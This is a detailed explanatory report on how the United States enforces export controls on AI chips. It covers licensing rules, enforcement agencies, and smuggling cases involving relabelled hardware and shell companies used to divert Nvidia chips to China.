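# Enforcing US export controls on AI chips: shell companies, concealable hardware and chip tracking

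## What is controlled and who enforces the controls

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to certain countries and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules, decides on licences and enforces the controls. China is the main target. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes successive administrations as trying to preserve an American lead in advanced computing and slow China's progress, including in defence and intelligence. The controls work only to the extent that BIS and the sellers can tell who is buying the chips and where the chips go afterwards.

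An AI chip here is an advanced processor for training or running AI models. Buyers receive it as a module, as a card that slots into a computer, or already installed in a server. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The controls cover only the more powerful chips, and the processors in ordinary phones and laptops fall far below the threshold. BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the two entries that matter most as 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. A central measure in the controls is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the operations a chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

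### Which sales need a licence

The first controls, introduced in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. They were based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia lowered that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the slower A800 and H800 to China. A year later BIS replaced the data-speed test with one based on processing power and its density on the chip. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), to stop transshipment, which means sending goods to their real destination through an intermediate country. Since November 2023 companies headquartered in China have needed a licence wherever they take delivery. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, amid questions over whether Chinese AI companies had acquired chips through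 operations in countries like Malaysia.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also added new licence requirements. The following account of the controls at the end of 2026 draws on lawyers' summaries of the 2026 rule, including Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

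| Destination or buyer | Licence for controlled AI chips |
|---|---|
| About 40 countries in the groups that BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5, China among them (D:5 is the group under a US arms embargo) | Required |
| Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever it operates | Required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required since 19 November 2026; companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports |
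| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities |
| Elsewhere | Generally not required, unless the seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power on a large scale to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country |

The one lawful channel to China covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers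 in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen whoever uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States before going to China, and the United States charges a 25% tariff when they enter. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do H200s that a Chinese company wants for a site outside China.

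Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped and gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The licensed sales still complicate enforcement, because an H200 in a Chinese data centre may be there lawfully and an investigator who finds one has to establish how it arrived.

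### Who does the enforcing

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes how BIS handles licences and keeps lists of foreign parties. BIS decides on licences together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, each of which makes its own recommendation. Disagreements go to a formal dispute process. The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to its security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy an inspection could not confirm.

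In those inspections, called end-use checks, US officials visit a foreign buyer either before BIS grants a license (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). BIS also has special agents who investigate suspected violations. Its enforcement arm had 247 funded positions in 2024 and covers all dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

BIS can impose civil penalties on American and foreign companies on its own authority. The Department of Justice handles criminal prosecutions, including indictments and extradition requests. Sometimes both act in the same matter, as in July 2025, when Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, settled with BIS and pleaded guilty in the Justice Department's case, at a combined cost of $140 million. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German manufacturer Bosch over sensors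 and software for the Chinese company Huawei. The Justice Department declined to bring charges, citing Bosch's voluntary disclosure and cooperation, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Customs and Border Protection polices the US border and, like BIS and the Census Bureau, can read the electronic declarations that exporters file. Abroad, US officials depend on other governments. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that tracing a chip through foreign companies requires direct access to their records and possibly inspections of their premises, which may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting even the buyers it has licensed in China.

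### How far liability reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which continue to apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. US agencies describe this principle as "the law follows the goods". If a reseller in Malaysia sends the chip to another country, that is a "reexport"; if the reseller hands it to someone else in Malaysia, that is an "in-country transfer". Either can need a licence, just as the first export did. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the regulations also cover some goods that were never in the United States: those with more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain direct products of American technology. The second category can include chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

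Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not authorised. Anyone who diverts a chip is liable, including foreigners. The seller's liability depends on what it knew. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding information, and it must inquire further when a transaction has a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag.

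BIS applied this definition in its case against Cadence, which had sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, and BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) treats the settlement as an escalation because BIS relied on the "high probability" part of the definition as well as on actual knowledge. Cadence's legal team had identified the link and worked to drop the customer, but exports to an associated entity followed. BIS charged those exports under a separate prohibition on proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

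The knowledge standard is broad, but it also protects sellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they knew, as the standard defines it, that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A seller that asks the right questions and receives false but plausible answers has a strong defence. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service lists the standard among the gaps in the controls.

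### One lawful sale, from Nvidia to a data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners or customers wants AI servers for its data centre. It could buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, but many chips take a longer route, which Avellar and Grunewald describe.

Nvidia first sells the chips to a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro. If the builder assembles the servers in the United States, it can sell them to a distributor there, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics. Neither sale between American companies is an export, so neither requires an export licence or declaration.

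The official checks begin when the distributor sells to a reseller in Malaysia. This shipment has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. BIS and the other three departments review the application, and BIS may order a pre-license check on the buyer. Before the servers leave, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System and receives a number as proof. Customs can compare the filing with the cargo. If the buyer were in Japan, the sale would need no licence and no official would have to approve the buyer beforehand, but the exporter or forwarder would still have to file the shipment's details.

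In Malaysia the reseller delivers the servers to the data centre. The licence and the EAR still bind everyone involved, but the export declaration must be filed by the exporter, which the EAR define as a person in the United States. The delivery in Malaysia therefore requires no new US filing. If the reseller wanted to send the servers to China instead, it would need a new licence, and BIS would learn of the plan only if the reseller applied for one or somebody reported it.

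Once the servers are running, BIS may send someone to inspect them, but that person has limited records to check them against. Avellar and Grunewald observe that licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, and the general record-keeping rules do not require a data centre to keep an inventory log. The records can therefore look the same whether a server that arrived in March stayed or left in June.

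### Names and objects

The first of two difficulties with this design is that the Entity List applies to the parties named on it, so a legally separate subsidiary that BIS has not listed has traditionally fallen outside it. When Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume partnerships with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own at least half of. It suspended the rule within weeks, during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that even in force, the rule would be based on ownership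 and would not automatically cover a company that a listed party merely controls, for instance through board seats.

The licence requirement for companies headquartered in China is wider because it doesn't rely on a list, but it still depends on someone identifying the ultimate parent. In many places, a new company with a clean name and a local director can be set up in days, while an addition to the Entity List has to pass through several departments. BIS added no one to the list in the first half of 2026.

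The other difficulty is that a licence authorises particular goods for a particular user and place, but the goods are portable and their owner can sell them. The authorities mostly have documents showing where the chips were supposed to go, and a determined smuggler can forge them. Avellar and Grunewald rate document tracing on its own as useful only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. Even a perfect check on the buyer would not prevent resale, because a genuine company with a genuine data centre can lawfully take delivery of a server and resell it the following week.

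## Why AI chips are easy to hide and resell

A company that wants to resell a server soon after delivery can sell the whole machine, or remove the part that holds the AI chips and sell only that. Smaller parts are worth more per kilogram and more closely resemble goods that need no licence.

### From a piece of silicon to a full rack

The processor in Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. A square of that area would be less than three centimetres across, and at the usual thickness of a silicon wafer the processor weighs under two grams. The smugglers in the court cases below did not trade in bare processors, which are useless until a manufacturer mounts them with memory on a circuit board.

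The smallest form in which a data centre can use an AI chip is a card. The H100 card weighs 1.2 kilograms and draws up to 350 watts, according to NVIDIA (2022). It plugs into a PCI Express slot, the type that ordinary computers use for graphics cards. Puget Systems, an American computer builder, lists a later version, the H100 NVL, at 267 by 112 by 42 millimetres.

Larger AI systems generally use a faster version, a module that draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA (2023). Eight modules sit on a shared circuit board, called a baseboard, which links them at high speed. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* lists a full baseboard at 24 kilograms, with a typical power draw of 5,600 watts.

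The weight rises steeply once the baseboard is installed in a server with conventional processors, power supplies and fans. Nvidia's eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. Lenovo lists a comparable machine at about 103 kilograms. The heaviest of these systems, the GB300 NVL72, is a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026), a vendor's guide, puts it at 1.36 tonnes and 120 kilowatts. Lenovo Press describes its cooling as a mixture of liquid and air.

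In October 2024, a Houston company that was secretly buying for a customer in Shenzhen paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, The Wire China found in court records. That is $180,000 per baseboard, or $22,500 per chip. This was a supplier's price inside the United States, and the final buyer in China presumably paid more. The table applies the $22,500 price to every chip.

| Form | Chips | Weight | Power | Weight per chip | Value of the chips per kilogram |
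|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 1 | 1.2 kg | 350 W | 1.2 kg | about $19,000 |
| H100 baseboard | 8 | 24 kg | 5.6 kW | 3 kg | $7,500 |
| DGX H100 server | 8 | 130 kg | 10.2 kW | 16 kg | about $1,400 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,360 kg | 120 kW | 19 kg | about $1,200 |

The last two values are too low because they leave out the rest of the machine and price the rack's newer chips as if they were H100s. Even so, all four forms are worth more per kilogram than cigarettes, which are commonly smuggled. A kilogram of cigarettes is roughly 50 packs, worth $500 at $10 a pack. A kilogram of H100 cards is worth more than thirty times as much.

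A large suitcase filled to 23 kilograms, a common airline limit, could hold 14 cards if the case and padding weighed five kilograms. The cards would take up only a fraction of the space and, at $22,500 each, would be worth $315,000. A single baseboard would exceed the limit, so baseboards travel as freight. Messages in one smuggling case record a consignment of 30 units, apparently baseboards, on three pallets. Ten baseboards on a pallet hold 80 chips worth $1.8 million and weigh 240 kilograms before packaging. The same 80 chips in DGX H100 servers would fill ten crates weighing 1.7 tonnes in total, based on the packaged weight that NVIDIA (2023) gives for the server.

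### Why a boxed chip attracts little attention

An AI chip draws its power from the server. In a box, it has no power or network connection, so it cannot send a signal and nobody can determine its location remotely. An inspector also cannot use a cryptographic key stored inside the chip until someone switches the chip on.

The inspector therefore has to rely on appearance and paperwork. The card has the shape and connector of a graphics card. A baseboard is a circuit board with rows of heat sinks, and only someone who knows the product would recognise it if it were mislabelled. A generic name on the paperwork also makes chips harder to identify. The papers for one batch of A100 chips described them as "PCIE modules". BIS special agent Fox (2025) notes in *Criminal Complaint* that goods of that name often fall under EAR99, the residual category for items that usually need no licence.

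The tariff codes that customs authorities use to set duties and compile statistics are also coarse. They separate computers from computer parts, but not chips above a performance threshold from those below it. That distinction appears in a different code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which corresponds to an entry on the Commerce Control List. The exporter or its forwarder supplies the ECCN, and choosing the right one takes some knowledge. Fox places A100 modules under 3A090, H100 and H200 chips and their baseboards under 4A090, and Super Micro servers containing A100 baseboards under 5A002.

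Exporters must file a declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence, so even one H100 card requires a declaration. But an officer can catch a false description only by opening the box or noticing something odd in the declaration.

Serial numbers offer limited protection because manufacturers print them on removable labels, and an inspector cannot tell from the label alone whether it is the machine's original one. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that two brokers used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between servers before an inspection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

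AI chips are easy to resell because the hardware is standard. The H100 card fits servers from many manufacturers, and each server holds one to eight cards. Modules are less flexible because they need a matching baseboard, but many companies build servers around Nvidia's baseboards.

Older chips also remain in demand. In mid-2025 BIS valued 85 modules of the A100, one of the first chips controlled, at about $663,000, or $7,800 each. In a separate case, prosecutors told a court that a scheme had shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

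The potential supply of second-hand chips is large. Nvidia told CNBC that millions of controlled chips are in service (Newsio, 2025). Its spokesman John Rizzo says the company's export controls extend to sales of older products on the secondary market (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Nvidia can scrutinise the sales its partners report, but two private owners can trade a card without telling the company.

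### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* announced in December 2025, shows smugglers using many of these properties. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That total includes attempts, so it does not measure what reached China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that there were more than 7,000 chips. Fox's affidavit puts Hao Global's purchases from one American supplier at $60 million or more.

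Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. Both pleaded not guilty. The details below about them and the relabelling come mainly from sworn statements by two BIS agents and remain allegations.

Hsu had little trouble exporting his first shipment, the 60 baseboards. He told Lenovo that the chips were for an American customer. A courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. In February 2025 he tried to export part of a second order through Atlanta, but BIS agents seized baseboards with false shipping information. According to The Wire China, he then started using a network of warehouses around New York.

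The relabelling took place in those warehouses. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) describes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", in which Gong allegedly assigned the work. One member posted a photo of a chip beside a measuring tape, and another explained that two new labels had to cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. On 29 April 2025 a member reported that the group had finished 60 units. The new labels carried the name SANDKYAN, a brand agents could find no trace of. Labels on the outer boxes gave false product and serial numbers and described the contents as "Adapter Group".

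The export filings also described the goods falsely. From 12 March until at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared them as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". It gave their destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport, stated that no licence was required and left the ECCN field blank. O'Neill calls the blank field a known tactic for concealing what a shipment contains, yet the filings continued for two months. Agents searched for the filings in May, the month they learned of the warehouse. Once they knew the false description, they could search past records for it, and they found an earlier shipment of 23 "Sandkyan" pieces addressed to a logistics company in Hong Kong.

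The decisive information came from people in the supply chain. On 10 May a representative of the company that ran the warehouse told agents that 14 pallets were in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. The orders the company received typically gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets. On 12 May an undercover agent went to the warehouse and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels. One of them said this was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods the next day.

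BIS valued the haul at about $30.3 million. It included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Super Micro servers and 14 boxes of H200 units. It also included 23 Nvidia baseboards whose model the agents could not determine, even with the boards in hand, because someone had altered the labels.

The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return. They insisted on an inspection first, which Yuan allegedly helped organise. On 27 May the inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against photographs of the altered boards, and the money arrived the same day. When three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, BIS detained it.

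A smaller consignment shows how quickly the paperwork can change. On 28 May an employee of Yuan's company, who was cooperating with the agents, told them that Nvidia chips were in its Virginia office. These were the 85 A100 modules, in 26 boxes on one pallet. The employee was told to cut off the Nvidia labels, did so, and gave them to the agents. By 3 June the pallet was in a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. Its labels now described "contactor controllers" and its packing slip named a company in Germany. After agents visited, the documents changed again, and the chips were due to fly to Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment on 6 June. The agents could follow it through two changes of paperwork because the employee had told them where it started.

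### Whole servers travel too

Some of the largest alleged smuggling schemes moved complete servers, even though their weight should make them harder to smuggle. A packed DGX H100 weighs 170 kilograms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company over servers sent to China. The servers were shipped in 2023 and 2024 through Malaysia and Singapore, where restrictions did not apply, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

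In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of them to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Even at $500,000 each, that would be about 1,000 servers, weighing some 130 tonnes if each was as heavy as a DGX H100. One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

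Concealing the hardware matters less in schemes of this kind. A server can leave the United States openly, described as a server, if the paperwork lists a buyer and a country that need no licence. The deception is about who will receive it and where it will go next. In the Super Micro case, the servers were physically disguised later, when they were put in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. The servers' weight makes such a scheme more expensive and brings in more haulage and warehouse companies, any of which might keep a record or talk to an investigator, but it has not prevented large-scale diversion.

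### Can smuggled chips run?

Nvidia argues that the main obstacle is using smuggled chips once they have been delivered. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that assembling data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The company says that data centres are large and complicated, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

The roughly 7,000 chips in Hsu's case would fill about 880 eight-chip servers. At full load, these could draw 9 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat that the building's cooling system must remove. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and a floor that can bear more than a tonne. Its owner must also arrange an electricity supply and find people who can install and repair the system. The H100 card comes with a five-year subscription to Nvidia's business software, which the customer activates on the company's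 website. Activation gives Nvidia a chance to notice the chip, but an owner who avoids it goes without the subscription's support.

Buyers appear to think they can overcome these obstacles. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the people behind the New Jersey shipment paid another $1 million to get it back. Buyers would be unlikely to spend this much on hardware that nobody could run.

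People outside Nvidia also have the necessary skills. Yuan's company installs and manages data centres, and its parent, Beijing Asiacom, is a data-centre provider whose customers include Alibaba and Tencent. A smuggled server can go into a data centre that already has power, cooling and staff, including one that runs lawfully bought Nvidia chips.

In early 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior Trump administration official as saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States has not cleared for sale to China. This is some direct evidence of use, though not proof. It suggests that people inside the government think a leading Chinese developer could use such chips.

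Nvidia's argument is strongest for the biggest systems. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that the most advanced models require. But he said a few thousand chips could still serve research institutions or military users, who often run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users, citing Chinese guidelines that favour domestic chips. The Super Micro case makes Heim's upper limit less certain, because $2.5 billion buys about 40,000 chips at $500,000 per eight-chip server.

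### Where each form is easiest to notice

Chips are easier to detect when they are running than when they are boxed, though mainly for people near them. A Chinese power company or landlord can notice a cluster that draws several megawatts, but BIS cannot count on their help.

AI chips are hardest to catch in the form of cards. A parcel of cards looks like any other shipment of computer parts, and each card draws only 350 watts, so a few in an ordinary server barely affect a building's electricity use. The best time to catch them is at the original sale, when the seller still has the goods, the serial numbers and the buyer's name.

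Baseboards are exposed to detection for a little longer because they move as freight, and someone has to store and relabel them. Agents found baseboards at that stage in New Jersey. Once baseboards labeled "adapters" are on an aircraft, an officer would need a reason to open the box.

A whole server is hardest to catch during its first shipment, when its description is accurate and only what the buyer has said about the purchase is false. Inspectors have a better chance after delivery, when the server should be running at a known address and they can check whether it is there. Racks are easy to notice both in transit and in operation. An owner can hardly run one without a specially prepared site, so investigators can look for the site as well as the chips.

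## How shell companies get past checks on buyers

Before selling an AI chip, a company can check the buyer's name against the Entity List and the government's other lists of restricted parties. This works against a company like Huawei, which has factories, a brand and contracts in its own name and would lose much by starting again under another. But a seller learns almost nothing from the check about a company registered last month. The check finds no match for either an honest start-up or a shell company, which is a registered company that hides who is buying and does little or no real business.

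### From registration to resale

Smugglers can order chips through a company they already own or one they register for the purpose. The company provides a legal buyer for the invoice, a delivery address and a bank account. Prosecutors allege that the people behind Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, first identified potential customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, according to Fortune (2025).

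The seller then runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Avellar and Grunewald say the usual check consists mostly of collecting financial statements and documents showing the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and declared affiliations. Some exporters also compare these details with a business registry. A shell company can answer many of the questions truthfully. Its registration is genuine, and being new explains its lack of past customers. Its organisers have to lie mainly about where the chips will go.

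Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, is accused of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he and others allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One purchase order, for about $7.6 million, covered 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Lui has pleaded not guilty, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*.

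If a seller or an investigator starts asking questions, the organisers can rename the company or abandon it and set up another. This costs them little more than a registration fee, and the next seller's screening again finds nothing. Often they can operate for a long time before they need to do this. Prosecutors say the Janford conspiracy ran for more than two years, from September 2023 to November 2025.

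Registering a replacement company is quick and cheap. A simple online application in Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia or Florida typically goes through within days, sometimes within hours, and official fees are generally $100 to $500. Singapore and Malaysia require a director who lives in the country, and Hong Kong requires a local company secretary, but agents sell these services. Suppliers can also accept a new company quickly. CBS News found that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, California, was an Nvidia partner within 10 weeks of its incorporation.

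Adding a company to the Entity List takes far longer, and BIS publishes additions in batches. Miller & Chevalier counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. There were none in the first half of 2026, so a shell that BIS identified in November 2025 would have stayed off the list for at least another seven months. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until around the start of December 2026. For well over a year after Nvidia stopped, another seller that checked only the government's lists would have found no reason to refuse Megaspeed.

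### A property company that bought supercomputers

Janford Realtor never took part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company. It claimed to have an office at a busy Tampa intersection, but FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* calls the address phony.

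The indictment describes four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly took the 400 A100 chips mentioned earlier to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China and never applied for a licence. The government still has to prove these charges against each defendant.

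BIS's guidance tells exporters to look for orders that do not fit the buyer's business, and a property company's order for supercomputers is a clear example. If the charges are right, this warning sign did not help here because the seller was part of the scheme. Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama supplied the chips, is one of the defendants. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as Bitworks, a distributor of AI hardware, and reports that it acquired the goods legally.

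Bitworks's own suppliers would therefore have been checking a plausible buyer, since Bitworks was a hardware company. The implausible buyer was Bitworks's customer, which bought the hardware in a domestic sale that no export official reviewed. A know-your-customer (KYC) check works only if the person doing it wants to find out whether the buyer is legitimate, and manufacturers usually check only their own customers.

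### American companies with Chinese parents

Aivres, a Californian server builder, is much larger than Janford and operates openly. It shared a name with its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after BIS put Inspur Group and some associated companies on the Entity List in March 2023. The New York Times found that Aivres kept the same offices and workforce, according to Eastern Mirror. The company itself is not on the list. Nvidia gives it "elite" status, the highest tier of its partner programme.

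Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Asia Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in the region, which does not require shipping servers to China, and that the trade records do not establish illegal transfers to China.

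A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, traced one of these sales. Aivres sold 32 racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat bought them after Aivres helped it sign up a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as the client. Export control lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules of the time.

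A search for Aivres's former name would lead to a group on the US Entity List. RiCloud AI presents a different problem, because its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is Chinese but not on the list. Yuxing is based in Shenzhen, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. CBS News reports that its chief executive has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military. The US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing, and Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks on RiCloud AI.

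A seller looking for orders that do not fit the buyer would also have had reason to ask about one of RiCloud AI's leases. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. Agencia's net income in 2025 was $609,000. Agencia took on data-centre commitments of between $488 million and $598 million after Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, became its chairman too. It described the move as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. Companies do change their line of business, and nothing in the reporting shows that this lease was unlawful.

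Both companies benefit from a gap in the checks on buyers that doesn't depend on deception. Nvidia's sale to a company in California is domestic no matter who owns the buyer, and when the chips leave the country, the exporter is an American company with an established place in Nvidia's supply chain.

### Licensed companies with empty offices

Sellers have limited means of investigating a foreign company. The government has greater resources to review licence applications, but it can still approve a company with few visible signs of existence. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026), a reprint of reporting by The New York Times, describes two such companies, New Matrix and Maginfra. The Commerce Department had cleared both to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into servers for other customers.

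New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026. A reporter who went to its address, in an industrial park in north-west Beijing, found an unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not listed in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. When it received its approval, it was registered at a compound that thousands of other companies also use as an address on paper. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity fund that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

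Maginfra's address led to a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Workers on the floor had not seen anyone use it. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of Inspur, because the two share personnel and patents. If they are right, at least two companies linked to Inspur but using other names, one in California and one in China, were still free to handle Nvidia's chips after Inspur was listed.

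A company whose registered address is empty is not necessarily a shell, because a young assembler may register one address and do its work in another company's factory. Ties between owners are weaker evidence than a controlling stake. New Matrix and Maginfra had licences, so they could lawfully buy the chips on the terms of those licences. It is harder to establish whom they were buying for, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that their customers are unclear.

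About two dozen Chinese companies had received approval by then, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD. BIS said it vets every application thoroughly, according to The Insider's *NYT*. It may have had information that reporters lacked, such as the names of the final customers. Still, the signs that worried the analysts were in corporate records, and a visit was enough to show that the offices were empty.

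### Red flags and the duty to ask

The oldest legal safeguard against shell companies is the seller's duty to follow up on red flags. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a configuration that doesn't suit the place where the buyer says it will be used. The seller has to ask the buyer for an explanation and judge whether it makes sense. If doubts remain, the seller should stop the sale or refer the matter to BIS, usually by applying for a licence. It also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the goods.

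This duty works best against careless front companies. Janford's name alone was a red flag, but its organisers could have avoided that by calling the company a cloud provider. A new cloud provider has an obvious reason to buy AI servers, and its lack of history is normal.

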